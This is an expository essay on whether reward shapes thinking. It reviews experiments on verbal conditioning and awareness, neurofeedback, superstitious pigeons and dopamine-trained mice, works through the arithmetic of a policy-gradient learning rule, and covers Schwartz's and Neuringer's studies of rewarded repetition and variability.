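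People have to want to follow the rule as well as know it. In a 1962 study, Dulany found that performance correlated 0.71 with what people said they had intended to say, 0.57 with what they thought the experimenter wanted, and only 0.36 with what they thought earned the reward. Spielberger and two other colleagues also found that people who knew the rule and wanted the approval improved more than those who knew it and didn't care about approval. Giving a pigeon food and saying "good" to a student may therefore work quite differently, even if both make a behaviour more frequent.

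One experiment still supports the behaviourists' view. Dixon and William Oakes gave some of their 100 students a colour-naming task between sentences, to give them less chance to think about the rule. These students learned as much as the others, but their learning was no longer clearly related to the awareness they reported. The reward may have acted automatically, or naming colours may have made the students forget, by the time of the interview, guesses they had briefly acted on.

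On balance, the evidence weighs against Greenspoon's original interpretation. *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* replaced the interview with a more objective measure and again found improvement only in people who were aware. The psychologist William Brewer (1972) extended the argument to all conditioning in adults. With *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, he sent his department a draft chapter and claimed in its title that there was "no convincing evidence" for either operant or classical conditioning in adult humans.

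### Pleasant words and nonsense syllables

Brewer's claim covers even simple reflexes. *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink* paired a visual signal with a puff of air to the eye. Many people paid attention to both events but never noticed the connection, and they didn't learn to blink more at that signal than at others. Telling people about the connection greatly increased learning.

Conditioned likes and dislikes have raised the same dispute. Staats and Staats (1957), in *Meaning Established by Classical Conditioning*, repeatedly paired nonsense syllables with words that shared a meaning. In their best-known version, one syllable came with pleasant words such as "beautiful" and another with unpleasant ones such as "ugly". Afterwards, people rated the first syllable as more pleasant. Psychologists now call a change in liking from such pairings "evaluative conditioning".

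Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, suspected that the students were giving the ratings they thought the experimenter wanted. He repeated the procedure with 288 students, using the syllables "yof" and "wuh", and then asked what they had noticed and when. A student's ratings of the two syllables could differ by at most 6 points.

| What the student had realised before rating | Average difference in the expected direction |
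| --- | --- |
| Neither the pairings nor the expected ratings | −0.02 |
| The pairings but not the expected ratings | 0.11 |
| Both | 4.6 |

The average for all students was 1.37, so the roughly 30 per cent who had realised both things were enough to produce the entire effect. Students tested near the end of a psychology course also showed an effect almost twice as large as those tested at the start, presumably because they were better at guessing what a psychologist wanted. In an earlier study by Page, a woman explained that she had marked Bill, her husband's name, as bad for the purposes of the experiment, although she didn't dislike it.

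Page's table is striking, but the middle row had only 18 students, and all the students were recalling afterwards what they had known earlier. In 1966 Chester Insko and Oakes had found that knowing what ratings the experimenter expected added nothing beyond knowing the pairings. Their result is consistent with a real change in liking among people who notice the pairings.

Later research has found that the pairings do change ratings, but there is only weak evidence that they do so in people who haven't noticed them. In 2010 Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 214 studies and found a moderate average effect of about half a standard deviation. It was larger when people were aware of the pairings. In 2021 Tal Moran and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on unaware learning with 1,478 adults. They found a small effect when they used the original test to exclude aware people, and no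 effect when they used any of three other tests.

### Rewarding a pattern of brain activity

People can hear their own words and look for a rule in them, but looking for a rule in the activity of their own visual cortex is much harder. In decoded neurofeedback, researchers train a computer to recognise the brain activity that goes with seeing a particular thing, then reward the person whenever similar activity appears.

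Kazuhisa Shibata and colleagues published the first well-known demonstration in 2011. Participants lay in a brain scanner and looked at striped patches tilted in one of three directions, while a computer learned to identify the tilt from activity in the early visual areas at the back of the brain. On later days, participants trained without seeing any stripes. The researchers asked them to somehow use the back of their brain to make a green disc as large as possible, and paid them more when it was larger. The size of the disc depended on how closely their brain activity resembled the pattern for one of the three tilts.

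Participants learned to enlarge the disc. Afterwards they were better at recognising the chosen tilt, but not the other two, which suggests that the training had changed how they saw. The methods they reported using had nothing to do with stripes. When the researchers explained that the disc had depended on one of the three tilts, participants guessed which one no better than chance.

This is stronger evidence of learning without awareness than Greenspoon's, but Dulany's objection still applies. Participants knew they were supposed to control the disc and were trying out ways to do it. Suppose one of them happened to let their attention drift along a diagonal of the screen, saw the disc grow, and did it again. The money would have reinforced the drifting, and the drifting would have produced the brain pattern, just as the guess about categories produced plurals. This participant could still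 fail to name the tilt that earned the money, because that question tests whether people know the researchers' rule, and Dulany's participants didn't know the rule about plurals either.

In 2016, Michal Ramot and colleagues linked pleasant and unpleasant sounds to activity in two visual areas, one that responds to faces and one that responds to places, without telling participants that they were being trained. Activity still shifted in the rewarded direction in many participants, and connections between brain areas changed. Because participants didn't know there was anything to control, they probably didn't use a deliberate strategy. Their minds still wandered, however, and a passing thought of a friend's face could have been followed by a pleasant sound and become more frequent. That would be conditioning of a thought, but the researchers didn't record what people were thinking about.

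Aurelio Cortese and colleagues reported a different kind of learning in 2020. Their participants chose between two options, and the better choice depended on a pattern in their own brain activity at that moment, which they couldn't perceive. Within about 200 trials, they chose better than chance. The money rewarded a choice made while the pattern was present, so the result is evidence that people can use a hidden brain state as a cue, but not that the state itself became more frequent.

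In a 2018 study, Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues tried the method on fear. They rewarded brain patterns associated with an animal the person was afraid of, such as a snake, without showing the animal during training. When people later saw that animal, they sweated less and had less activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in responses to threat. As the worry experiments showed, such physical reactions don't always match how afraid people feel.

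Neurofeedback studies therefore provide reasonable evidence that reward can make a brain pattern more frequent even when the person can't say what the pattern is. A brain pattern is not necessarily a thought, though, and Shibata's participants didn't report that tilted stripes kept coming to mind. To find out what the money had strengthened, researchers could scan participants again without the disc or payment, asking them to repeat what they did during training and then to do something else. If the pattern appeared only when they repeated what they did in training, the reward had probably taught them a method that produced it. If it appeared just as often during the other activity, the case for direct conditioning would be stronger.

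## Why a rewarded result says little about the process behind it

In the neurofeedback studies, the money depended on participants' brain activity, even if they couldn't say what that activity was. Rewards can also arrive for reasons unrelated to the learner. Skinner argued that such rewards still strengthen behaviour, because conditioning depends only on what comes shortly before the reward.

### Food on a clock

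Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock-controlled food hopper swung within reach for five seconds about every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. None of these habits was noticeable before the regular feeding began.

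Skinner attributed the rituals to chance. If a bird happens to be turning when the food appears, it turns more often afterwards. It is then more likely to be turning the next time food appears, which strengthens the turning again. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) call this a positive feedback loop.

The loop works best when the food comes often. Skinner found conditioning much weaker with a minute between feedings, when the bird does many other things that bring no food. But once a ritual had formed, it could survive longer gaps. One bird hopped from side to side for hours with food only once a minute. When the food stopped, the bird made more than 10,000 hops before it more or less gave up. Skinner restarted the timed feedings and the hopping came back. After he extinguished it a second time and restarted the feedings again, the bird paced around the cage instead and never returned to hopping.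 We would expect a different ritual the second time if chance had picked the first one.

Skinner compared the birds with card players who have rituals for changing their luck, and with bowlers who twist an arm after releasing the ball. A thought could be reinforced in the same way, for example if a gambler happened to be picturing his grandmother when he won.

### What the pigeons did between feedings

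Skinner described the rituals but didn't report systematically when they occurred between feedings. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) reported this timing in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, and an observer pressed buttons to record what each bird was doing from second to second. Some birds had more than 100 daily sessions on one schedule.

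The birds settled into two kinds of behaviour. Soon after eating, they turned in circles, flapped their wings or sidled along the wall, and these activities differed from bird to bird. As the next feeding approached, they stopped and began to peck, usually at the wall that held the hopper. All four birds ended up pecking just before food, which is hard to explain if each had acquired its ritual by chance.

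Skinner's explanation fits the early sessions even less well. At first, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the hopper opening, so food most often followed this behaviour. By his account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird made this switch between its seventh and eighth sessions, although it hadn't pecked in any earlier session.

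Staddon and Simmelhag thought classical conditioning came closer to the truth. Pigeons peck at food, so they also peck in advance when the time since the last feeding predicts more food. The irregular schedule made it possible to check this. It happened to include no gaps between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited 13 seconds would not be fed until at least 21 seconds had passed. Two birds pecked slightly less during this stretch, and one of them briefly went back to turning.

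They also listed problems with their own explanation. It doesn't account for why the birds pecked at the wall rather than the feeder. One bird kept its head in the hopper as its last activity until the schedule changed, and other laboratories had seen long-lasting rituals without pecking. They therefore proposed a broader account in which the situation and the animal's inherited tendencies supply suitable behaviours, and reinforcement then eliminates some of them. Timberlake and Lucas later found support for the role of inherited feeding habits. When they put the hopper in the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled as if foraging on the ground.

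In *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner stood by his original observation, writing that he was "quite sure" of it and had repeated it many times, often in lectures. His observation and the later ones may both be accurate, because the striking movements early in an interval could be what a lecture audience notices. But four closely recorded birds are enough to show that food doesn't always strengthen whatever it most often follows, and what the animal tends to do around food also matters.

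### Dopamine for a chosen movement

A pigeon has to approach the hopper and eat, so the experimenter can't easily tell which movement the reward strengthened. Tang, Paixao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, avoided this problem by not using food. They fitted mice with motion sensors, sorted each animal's movements into about 35 kinds, and chose one kind to reward. Whenever the mouse made that movement, a computer switched on a light that made dopamine cells in its brain fire for 0.6 seconds. The resulting dopamine burst resembled the one sugar produces in a hungry mouse. Fifteen mice had cells that responded to the light, and ten control mice did not.

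After 10 to 15 bursts, the 15 mice were making the chosen movement reliably more often. Their other movements changed too:

| Kind of movement | Early in training | After many bursts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chosen movement | More frequent | The most frequent of all |
| Similar movements | More frequent | Many fall back |
| Very different movements | Less frequent | Mostly still less frequent |

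Movements that tended to come in the few seconds before a burst also became more frequent early on, but those that tended to come just after it did not. Computer errors can't explain this spread, because the computer rewarded the wrong movement only about once in 98,000 bursts.

When the researchers rewarded a different movement, the mice took it up and the old one fell back to its original rate. The researchers then delivered the dopamine bursts at random moments, at a rate matched to how often the mice had first made the new movement. That movement declined until the researchers paired it with dopamine again. Skinner's bird, by contrast, kept hopping for hours even though its food did not depend on hopping.

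In another experiment, the mice got dopamine only after making two chosen movements in the right order, though they could make other movements in between. Fourteen of 15 learned to do this, and those whose two movements naturally came close together learned fastest. The slower mice singled out the second movement before the first, and their performance tended to jump in sessions when the gap between the two had shrunk to less than about two to four seconds. If thoughts follow the same pattern, a reward should first strengthen the step just before it. For the taxpayer, that step might be opening the bank statement, weeks after looking up the rule.

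Tang and colleagues point out that an empty arena offers mice little to do, and that direct stimulation isn't the same as eating. Their experiment also trained movements, not thoughts. Thinking is harder to train because a guess that resembles careful thinking earns the full reward whenever it turns out right. In the experiment, movements that merely resembled the chosen one never earned dopamine, so repetition could distinguish them from it.

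### Three careful answers in ten

Lucky guesses can earn most of the reward. Suppose someone answering questions gets a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. They think carefully about 30 per cent of the questions and get 80 per cent of those right. They guess at the other 70 per cent and get 60 per cent of those right. Their average reward is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.66, of which 0.42 comes from guesses.

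Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule for learning from rewards of this kind, which researchers now call a policy gradient. He wrote it for networks of simple artificial units, but notes that the results hold for any learner that chooses at random and can adjust its probabilities. For two options it comes to:

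change in leaning = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × (choice − probability)

The leaning is a number that sets how often the person thinks carefully. The first bracket is a prediction error, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model. In the second bracket, the choice is 1 for careful thinking and 0 for guessing, and the probability is the current chance of careful thinking, here 0.3. The product of the two brackets is the push on the leaning from one question, before the learning rate scales it down.

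| What happens | How often | Reward − average | Choice − probability | Push towards careful thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful and right | 24% | 0.34 | 0.7 | +0.238 |
| Careful and wrong | 6% | −0.66 | 0.7 | −0.462 |
| Guessed and right | 42% | 0.34 | −0.3 | −0.102 |
| Guessed and wrong | 28% | −0.66 | −0.3 | +0.198 |

Weighting each push by how often it occurs gives an average of 0.0571 − 0.0277 − 0.0428 + 0.0554 = 0.042. A shorter calculation gives the same figure. The first bracket averages zero over all questions, so subtracting the probability in the second bracket doesn't change the average. Without that probability, only the careful answers contribute. They make up 0.3 of the total and do better than average by 0.80 − 0.66 = 0.14, so the average push is 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.042.

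The average push favours careful thinking. But right guesses, the most common event, push against it, and so do careful mistakes. Together these make up 48 per cent of questions. The push varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.20, nearly five times the average.

Averaging over n questions reduces this noise to 0.20/√n, the standard error. The average push is two standard errors from zero when 0.042 = 2 × 0.20/√n, so n is about 90. After only ten questions, there is still roughly a one in four chance that the pushes add up in favour of guessing.

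The change itself can be even slower. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average push would take about 180 questions to raise careful thinking from 30 to 50 per cent.

For the rule to hold, Williams assumes that the success rates stay the same, that one question doesn't affect the next, and that each reward depends only on the latest answer. The example also assumes that the person registers which process they used, that every question is new, and that careful thinking and guessing are cleanly separate. Real thinking probably violates all of these assumptions to some extent. The success rates are invented, and nobody has shown that people adjust their thinking by exactly this rule.

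### Changing what earns the reward

Suppose careful thinking and guessing both succeed 66 per cent of the time. The average push is then 0.3 × (0.66 − 0.66) = 0, however long the person practises, so rewarding success does not favour either. Luck may still lead them to think more carefully or less.

Skinner's pigeons are an extreme case of this, because food arrived whatever they did. Williams also discusses a simpler rule that leaves out the average reward and adjusts the probability of an action directly. Suppose a bird has a 30 per cent chance of turning when the food comes, and the learning rate is 0.2. The chance rises to 44 per cent if the bird is turning and falls to 24 per cent if it isn't. The average stays at 30 per cent (0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 24 = 30), but each feeding moves the bird's own chance up or down. In the long run, this feedback loop, which Skinner described, would leave about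 three in ten such birds always turning and the rest never turning. If a bird instead compares each reward with the average, food that always comes gives a prediction error of 0, and no ritual can form.

The comparison also helps in the two-process example. Without it, the average push is still 0.042, but the noise nearly doubles to 0.39 and the person needs about 350 questions instead of 90. Williams doesn't prove which comparison works best, but he reports a general belief that comparing rewards with what the learner expects improves learning.

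Now suppose the reward is how pleasant the answer feels. Careful thinking gives a pleasant answer 40 per cent of the time and guessing gives one 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because a guesser can pick the answer they like. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.75, so the push is 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.75) = −0.105. The reward now discourages careful thinking, and the push is distinguishable from the noise after only about 18 questions. If the reward combines pleasantness and correctness, the overall push still favours guessing when pleasantness makes up more than about 29 per cent of the reward.

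A teacher often sees only the answer, and the taxpayer may have forgotten how they reached theirs. Out of 100 questions, the person gets 24 right by thinking carefully and 42 right by guessing. The chance that a right answer came from careful thinking is therefore 24/66, or 36 per cent, so careful thinking gets that share of the credit. Guessing gets the other 64 per cent because the person guesses so often.

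This 36 per cent is a little more than the 30 per cent of questions that the person thinks carefully about. Careful thinking produces only 6/34, or 18 per cent, of the wrong answers. A learner who used these shares in place of the missing memory would get the same average push as before, 0.042. But to work out the shares, they would already have to know how often each process succeeds, which is what they were supposed to learn from the rewards. Without that knowledge, their best estimate after any answer remains 30 per cent, so the second bracket is 0 and they learn nothing about the two processes.

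### Learning to predict before learning to act

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that this kind of circle is common. He finds credit assignment problems in many places, including elections, law courts and computer programs.

One of these programs shows how a useless step in a chain of thought can get credit for the result. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland designed systems of small rules that activated one another. An early scheme for sharing credit, called the bucket brigade, rewarded the rule that produced a good output. That rule passed part of its reward to the rule that had activated it, and so on back through the chain. Some rules gained credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. A student who always tidies her pencils before working hard at a problem might come to value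 tidying in the same way.

Demski thinks learning to act is harder than learning to predict. Someone who predicts rain and sees sunshine knows which prediction was wrong and what it should have been. But when a plan gets a poor result, the planner doesn't know which part of it caused the result, or what another plan would have achieved. In his example, a company earns $100,000 in a quarter, and it's unclear whether its chief executive deserves praise or blame.

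A policy gradient deals with this by averaging over many rewards. In Demski's example, the company gives the executive a share of whatever it earns each quarter and relies on the errors to cancel out over time. Williams's rule for delayed rewards similarly credits every choice in an episode with the same final reward. Suppose the person in the example sees only a total score after each test of ten questions. The adjustment for each choice is still right on average, but it now includes the luck of the nine other answers. The person would need about 110 tests, or nearly 1,100 questions, to get as clear a result as they got from 90 questions marked one by one.

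Demski suspects that this method also needs the same situations to recur, which they seldom do in real life. He proposes learning to predict first, then using the predictions to judge actions. A company that understands its business can trace low profits to poor sales or high costs, and it can ignore a bad quarter that the wider economy caused. Similarly, a taxpayer who understands the rules can credit the handbook as soon as they find the right page, because their expected refund rises at that moment. They would give their thinking no credit for a refund that came from a clerical error.

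But the predictions then need protection from wishful thinking, because if people could make themselves feel successful by expecting success, they could no longer evaluate their actions reliably. This worry led Byrnes to separate learning what to expect from learning what to do. Demski finds needing two separate systems unsatisfying, and in discussion with readers he accepted that a simpler learner might manage without them. It would credit all its recent actions, giving less credit to older ones, and its mistakes should average out. Tang's mice seem to do something like this over a few seconds.

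### Judging thoughts by how they arose

In later writing, Demski argues that a learner should also get direct feedback on its thinking. People can often tell that a line of reasoning is bad without being able to say what harm it will do. In his view, we have to look at the whole chain that produced a thought such as "the desk counts" to judge it properly.

The judgement also has to carry over to new cases, since nobody can check every thought. An accountant who tells a taxpayer that claiming the desk was wishful thinking has helped little if the taxpayer claims the lamp instead. Judging is also a kind of thinking, so it can go wrong too. Nothing would check a separate inner judge, so Demski wants feedback to be able to reach every level of the system, including the standards used for judging.

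Byrnes replied that he had expected the main difficulty to be seeing the thoughts. In human minds, he wrote, thoughts about things, thoughts about those thoughts and so on are mixed together "in a big pot". Demski agreed that seeing them is hard, but said the design problem would remain even with a perfect view. He added that the levels don't need sorting if the learner can accept feedback of every kind. Another reader thought the problem was manageable and suggested a system that logs its thoughts, reads the log and corrects itself, including the part that reads the log.

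For people, Byrnes's point seems the more pressing. An accountant can read a taxpayer's written working but can't observe the moment when the taxpayer first hoped the desk would count. A report of that moment has the weakness Skinner saw in all reports of private events. People may also describe the reasoning they wish they had used.

Still, even imperfect process feedback can be very efficient. Suppose the reward is the accountant's approval, and the accountant approves 90 per cent of the careful answers and 10 per cent of the guesses. The average approval is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.34, so the push is 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.34) = 0.168, four times as strong as the push from right answers. It becomes distinguishable from the noise after about six questions. (Some people try to get a similar benefit by rewarding themselves as soon as they notice good thinking.) But if the accountant mistakes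 lengthy working for careful working, the person will just as quickly learn to write at length.

### What enough questions can do

Rewarding results can still improve the thinking behind them over many attempts. Williams proved that the average change always leads towards higher expected reward, unless no small change would raise it. This doesn't require anyone to inspect the thinking, or the learner to understand why one process works better. In the example, guessing wins many rewards, but careful thinking wins more per attempt, so over enough questions the learner shifts towards careful thinking. Similarly, dopamine first strengthened several wrong movements in Tang's mice, but the mice later narrowed their behaviour to the right one.

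The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference. If careful thinking succeeds 75 per cent of the time and guessing 65 per cent, the gap is half as large and the person needs about 380 questions instead of 90. A pupil who does 20 marked problems a day could answer that many in three weeks, but a taxpayer who files one return a year couldn't reach that number in a lifetime.

The questions also have to vary. If the same question keeps coming back, the person can repeat the answer that worked last time, as Skinner noted. When each question is new, old answers don't help, and the person mainly carries over the way they found them.

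The person also has to use the better process often enough to learn from it. At the original success rates of 80 and 60 per cent, someone who thinks carefully about only one question in 100 would need about 2,000 questions before the push could be distinguished from chance. Someone who already thinks carefully about half of them would need about 80.

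## Rewarding correct sequences and rewarding variety

The American psychologist Barry Schwartz set up a simple task in which people could keep repeating an answer that had worked without finding out why it worked. His paper *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (1982) reports the results of seven experiments with 115 undergraduates.

### Seventy ways to win

The students had two keys, which we'll call left (L) and right (R). They earned a reward whenever they pressed each key four times, in any order. Eight presses on two keys can come in 2⁸ = 256 orders, and 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 of these have four presses on each key. For example, LLLLRRRR, RRRRLLLL and LRLRLRLR all earn the reward.

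| Experiment | What the students faced | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Any of the 70 orders won | They settled into fixed orders |
| 2 | The rewards stopped | Their orders became more varied |
| 3 | Only some of the 70 orders won | They settled into fixed orders that won |
| 4 | Instructions to find the rule for winning | They didn't settle into fixed orders |
| 5 | Rule-finding after a period of earning rewards | The earlier rewards made them worse at it |
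| 6 | A requirement to vary their orders | They varied as little as they could, in a fixed pattern |
| 7 | Rule-finding after earlier rewards, with or without the same rewards still on offer | They were worse at it either way |

Students had good reason to settle on one order. LLLLRRRR wins every time, no other order wins more often, and a student might lose count while trying a new one. Pressing the keys at random wins only 70 times in 256, or 27 per cent of the time, so repetition earns the reward more often than careless variety does. But a student who counts to four on each key can use a new order every time and still win. The reward therefore doesn't favour repetition over careful variety, just as it didn't favour careful thinking over guessing when both succeeded equally often, and students probably settle into whichever habit is easier.

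Schwartz suggested that reward encourages people to repeat what has worked, and that this may bind several presses into a single unit of behaviour.

Not everyone settles into a fixed pattern. In *The Effects of Programmed Contingencies and Social Conditions on Response Stereotypy*, Barrett, Deitz, Gaydos and colleagues (1987) had people move a lighted square from one corner of a grid to the opposite one by any route. In one experiment 65 per cent of people developed fixed patterns, and in another 80 per cent did. People varied more when the experimenter stayed in the room, so the habit depends partly on the social setting.

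### Looking for the rule

Schwartz's fourth experiment is the most interesting one for a theory of thinking, because a change of instructions was enough to prevent the habit. Suppose a student has just won with LLLLRRRR and has three guesses about why. The guesses make different predictions about what to press next:

| Next order | "Only this exact order wins" | "Any order that starts with L wins" | "Any order with four of each wins" |
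| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLLLRRRR | Wins | Wins | Wins |
| LRLRLRLR | Loses | Wins | Wins |
| RRRRLLLL | Loses | Loses | Wins |

Pressing LLLLRRRR again brings another reward but doesn't help the student choose between the guesses. Pressing RRRRLLLL rules out two of the guesses if it wins, but it might lose, so only a student who wants to find the rule should try it.

Schwartz made a similar distinction in a paper on pigeons published the same year, *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*. He proposed that a reward both feels good and provides information, and that the good feeling, rather than the information, makes learners repeat themselves. The fourth experiment fits this idea, since students looking for information didn't get stuck. But they may simply have been following the instructions, which implied that they should try different things.

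The distinction helps explain the harm in the fifth experiment. Students who have been collecting rewards for a while have practised repeating themselves, which is a poor way to find a rule. The seventh experiment supports this explanation. Earlier reward also did harm there when the old rewards were no longer on offer, so the students can't just have been distracted by a chance to win more.

Schwartz (1988), in *The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior*, described four more experiments in which rewarding particular successful patterns harmed performance on later tasks, some of them quite different from the original one. He acknowledged that his training had combined two things, since students received rewards and the task also led them into a rigid habit. Either could have caused the harm. He still warned that if teachers used rewards widely enough, people might stop varying their behaviour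 intelligently. (Whether rewards also make people lose interest in a task is a separate question.)

### A study that found no harm

In *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990) tested the claim with three groups of college students. The first group earned rewards in training by pressing two keys in a particular sequence. The second group received rewards that didn't depend on what they pressed, and the third group had no training. Then all three groups looked for the rules behind a series of problems. Every problem required four presses on each key and something else.

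The groups solved the same number of problems and needed the same number of attempts.

| | Schwartz | Steele and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward during training | For winning orders | For a particular sequence in one group, regardless of the presses in another |
| Repetition during training | Developed under reward and loosened when the rewards stopped | Equally strong in both trained groups |
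| Effect on later rule-finding | Harmful | None |

Because the second group repeated themselves as much as the first, Steele and colleagues suggested that fixed orders come from practising the task, not from earning rewards. This doesn't quite follow, because the second group still received rewards, and Skinner would have said that a free reward strengthens whatever the student happened to press before it. To separate practice from reward, the study needed another group that practised without rewards. Practice is also an incomplete explanation of Schwartz's second experiment, where students' orders loosened when the rewards stopped, even though they had practised just as much. However, those students may have taken the missing rewards as a hint to try something else.

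The result on rule-finding is harder to dismiss. Both trained groups had become repetitive, and one had earned its rewards, but neither did worse than students with no training. In this version of the task, neither the rewards nor the rigid habit did noticeable harm, though a small effect could have gone undetected. More experiments support Schwartz, but they all come from his own work, and a separate team using a similar task didn't find the harm. It would be unwise to rely on his finding when deciding how to teach.

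### Rewarding something new

Schwartz's sixth experiment suggests that rewarding variety may be a remedy, but his students did only the minimum needed to meet the requirement. If each order only has to differ from the one before, for instance, a student can alternate between LLLLRRRR and RRRRLLLL forever, learning a slightly longer routine without learning to come up with new orders.

It is harder to tell whether reward can strengthen a way of generating behaviour. Karen Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly made the best-known attempt to do this in 1969, with two rough-toothed dolphins that they called porpoises. In each session, the trainer waited for a movement that nobody had seen the animal make before, then rewarded it for the rest of the session.

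The animals eventually began producing new jumps, turns and ways of swimming whenever a session started, including some that nobody had seen in the species. The movements became so complex that the researchers had trouble telling them apart. But Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues (2024) note in *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins* that the two animals didn't do equally well.

Yeater and her colleagues studied 12 bottlenose dolphins that had learned to respond to a hand gesture by doing something different each time. Several invented behaviours that their trainers had never taught them to do on cue. Dolphins with more experience of the task performed more kinds of behaviour, as we would expect if they were learning a general skill. But the trainers had introduced the gesture to entertain the animals, and hadn't planned or recorded how much practice each one got.

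A learner that only repeated rewarded movements would have failed Pryor's task from the second session onwards, so the porpoises were doing more than that. They may have learned to produce new movements, or they may simply have reacted to the loss of reward. Each session began with the old movements going unrewarded, and animals' behaviour becomes more variable when rewards stop. Holth's *Variability as an Operant?* mentions an example from the psychologist Iver Iversen, whose rats took photographs of themselves whenever they moved a pole. The rats posed in almost the same way every time while this was rewarded, and in many different ways soon after the rewards stopped.

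In 1973 Elizabeth Goetz and Donald Baer rewarded preschool children for each new shape they built with blocks, and the children built a growing variety of shapes. When Goetz and Baer rewarded repeated shapes instead, the children kept building the same shape. But the experimenters' comments also told the children what to do, so this study doesn't settle the matter either.

### Why Schwartz's pigeons did not vary

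Schwartz thought that reward couldn't produce variety. He based this on pigeons that pecked two keys to move a light across a five-by-five grid. A peck on one key moved the light a column to the right, and a peck on the other moved it down a row. Four pecks on each key brought the light from the top left corner to the bottom right and earned food. A fifth peck on either key ended the attempt without food.

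At first any of the 70 orders earned food. Each bird came to rely mostly on one of them, usually LLLLRRRR or RRRRLLLL, and after 40 sessions the birds earned food on 66 per cent of their attempts. Then Schwartz required each order to differ from the last, and the birds earned food on only 36 per cent of their attempts. Birds without this earlier training also failed. So did birds that he had first trained to alternate between LLLLRRRR and RRRRLLLL, even though continuing to alternate would have earned them food every time.

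In 1985 Suzanne Page (not the Page who studied nonsense syllables) and Allen Neuringer, of Reed College in Oregon, answered this with a simulation of Schwartz's task in which a computer chose between L and R at random. Choosing at random avoids getting stuck in a routine, but it still usually fails, because only 70 of the 256 possible orders have four pecks on each key. (Neuringer later printed this number as 72, but 70 is correct.) Random choice should therefore succeed about 27 per cent of the time, and in the simulation it succeeded 29 per cent of the time. Schwartz's pigeons had done slightly better than this, so pecking at random to vary more would have earned them less food.

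The rule also let a bird keep earning food with a single order, because its favourite order counted as different again after a mistake with five pecks on one key. A bird that alternated between its favourite and a mistake would earn food half the time. If it produced its favourite 66 per cent of the time and made mistakes at random otherwise, it would earn food on 0.66 × 0.34 = 22 per cent of attempts. Even occasional rewards can keep a habit going, and such a bird would never have earned food from any other order.

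Page and Neuringer then dropped the requirement for four pecks on each key. The birds could peck the keys eight times in any order except the one they had just used, and they earned food on more than 90 per cent of their attempts.

This explains why Schwartz's birds earned so little food, but only partly why they varied so little. Nergaard and Holth (2020) point out in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that when Page and Neuringer repeated Schwartz's experiment, their birds used a greater variety of orders with the four-peck requirement than without it, though they earned less food. In another comparison, the variety was almost the same either way.

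A short pause may be part of the explanation. In most of their experiments, Page and Neuringer switched the keys off for half a second after each peck, which Schwartz had not done. A psychologist named Morris later tested pauses with pigeons that had to peck four times in an order different from their last two. Fewer than 32 per cent of their orders earned food without pauses, compared with about 75 per cent with a two-second pause after each peck. Pigeons tend to peck rapidly at one key, and a pause breaks this up, but Nergaard and Holth say it is still unclear why pauses help so much. Pauses also help rats, which don't have the same tendency when pressing levers.

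### Fifty attempts without a repeat

Requiring each order to differ from the last is a weak test of variety, because alternating between two orders is enough to pass. Page and Neuringer therefore required each order to differ from all of the last five, and gradually raised this number to 50. A bird with a fixed routine would then have to cycle through at least 51 orders. A random generator needs no record of earlier orders, and would earn food on about 82 per cent of its attempts, because the chance that its next order matches none of the last 50 is (255/256)⁵⁰.

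The pigeons used more distinct orders as the requirement rose from five to 25, and slightly fewer when it reached 50. Page and Neuringer proposed that animals have an inborn process that generates behaviour more or less randomly, and that reward can make them use it. If this is right, the food strengthened a way of producing pecks, much as a reward might strengthen careful thinking without favouring any particular thought.

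They also had to rule out the possibility, which the porpoise work left open, that missing out on food is enough to make animals vary their behavior. The computer recorded which of a bird's attempts had earned food, and later it fed the same bird on the same attempts, whatever the bird pecked. If the third attempt had originally failed because it repeated an earlier order, the third attempt now brought no food even if its order was new. The birds received the same pattern of food in both conditions but varied much more when the food depended on varying. Other laboratories have found the same thing.

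The birds also learned to repeat or vary their sequences depending on the colour of the keys. When the keys were blue, only the order LRRLL earned food, and when they were red, the birds had to vary the order. The colour changed after every ten rewards. When Page and Neuringer swapped the meanings of the colours, the birds learned to vary under blue and repeat under red.

A 2002 experiment by Neuringer and two of his students used no colours or other signals to mark changes in the rule. Five rats had periods in which only four presses on the left lever earned food and periods in which they had to vary their presses. After a change in either direction, the rats' usual behaviour no longer earned food. When repetition began to earn food, they became steadily more repetitive. If losing rewards simply made them more variable, they would have varied more after both changes.

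In 1992 Neuringer rewarded pigeons for some repeated sequences and some new ones. The larger the share of food that went to new sequences, the more often the birds varied. Animals choosing between two keys usually divide their responses in a similar way, according to how much of the food each key provides.

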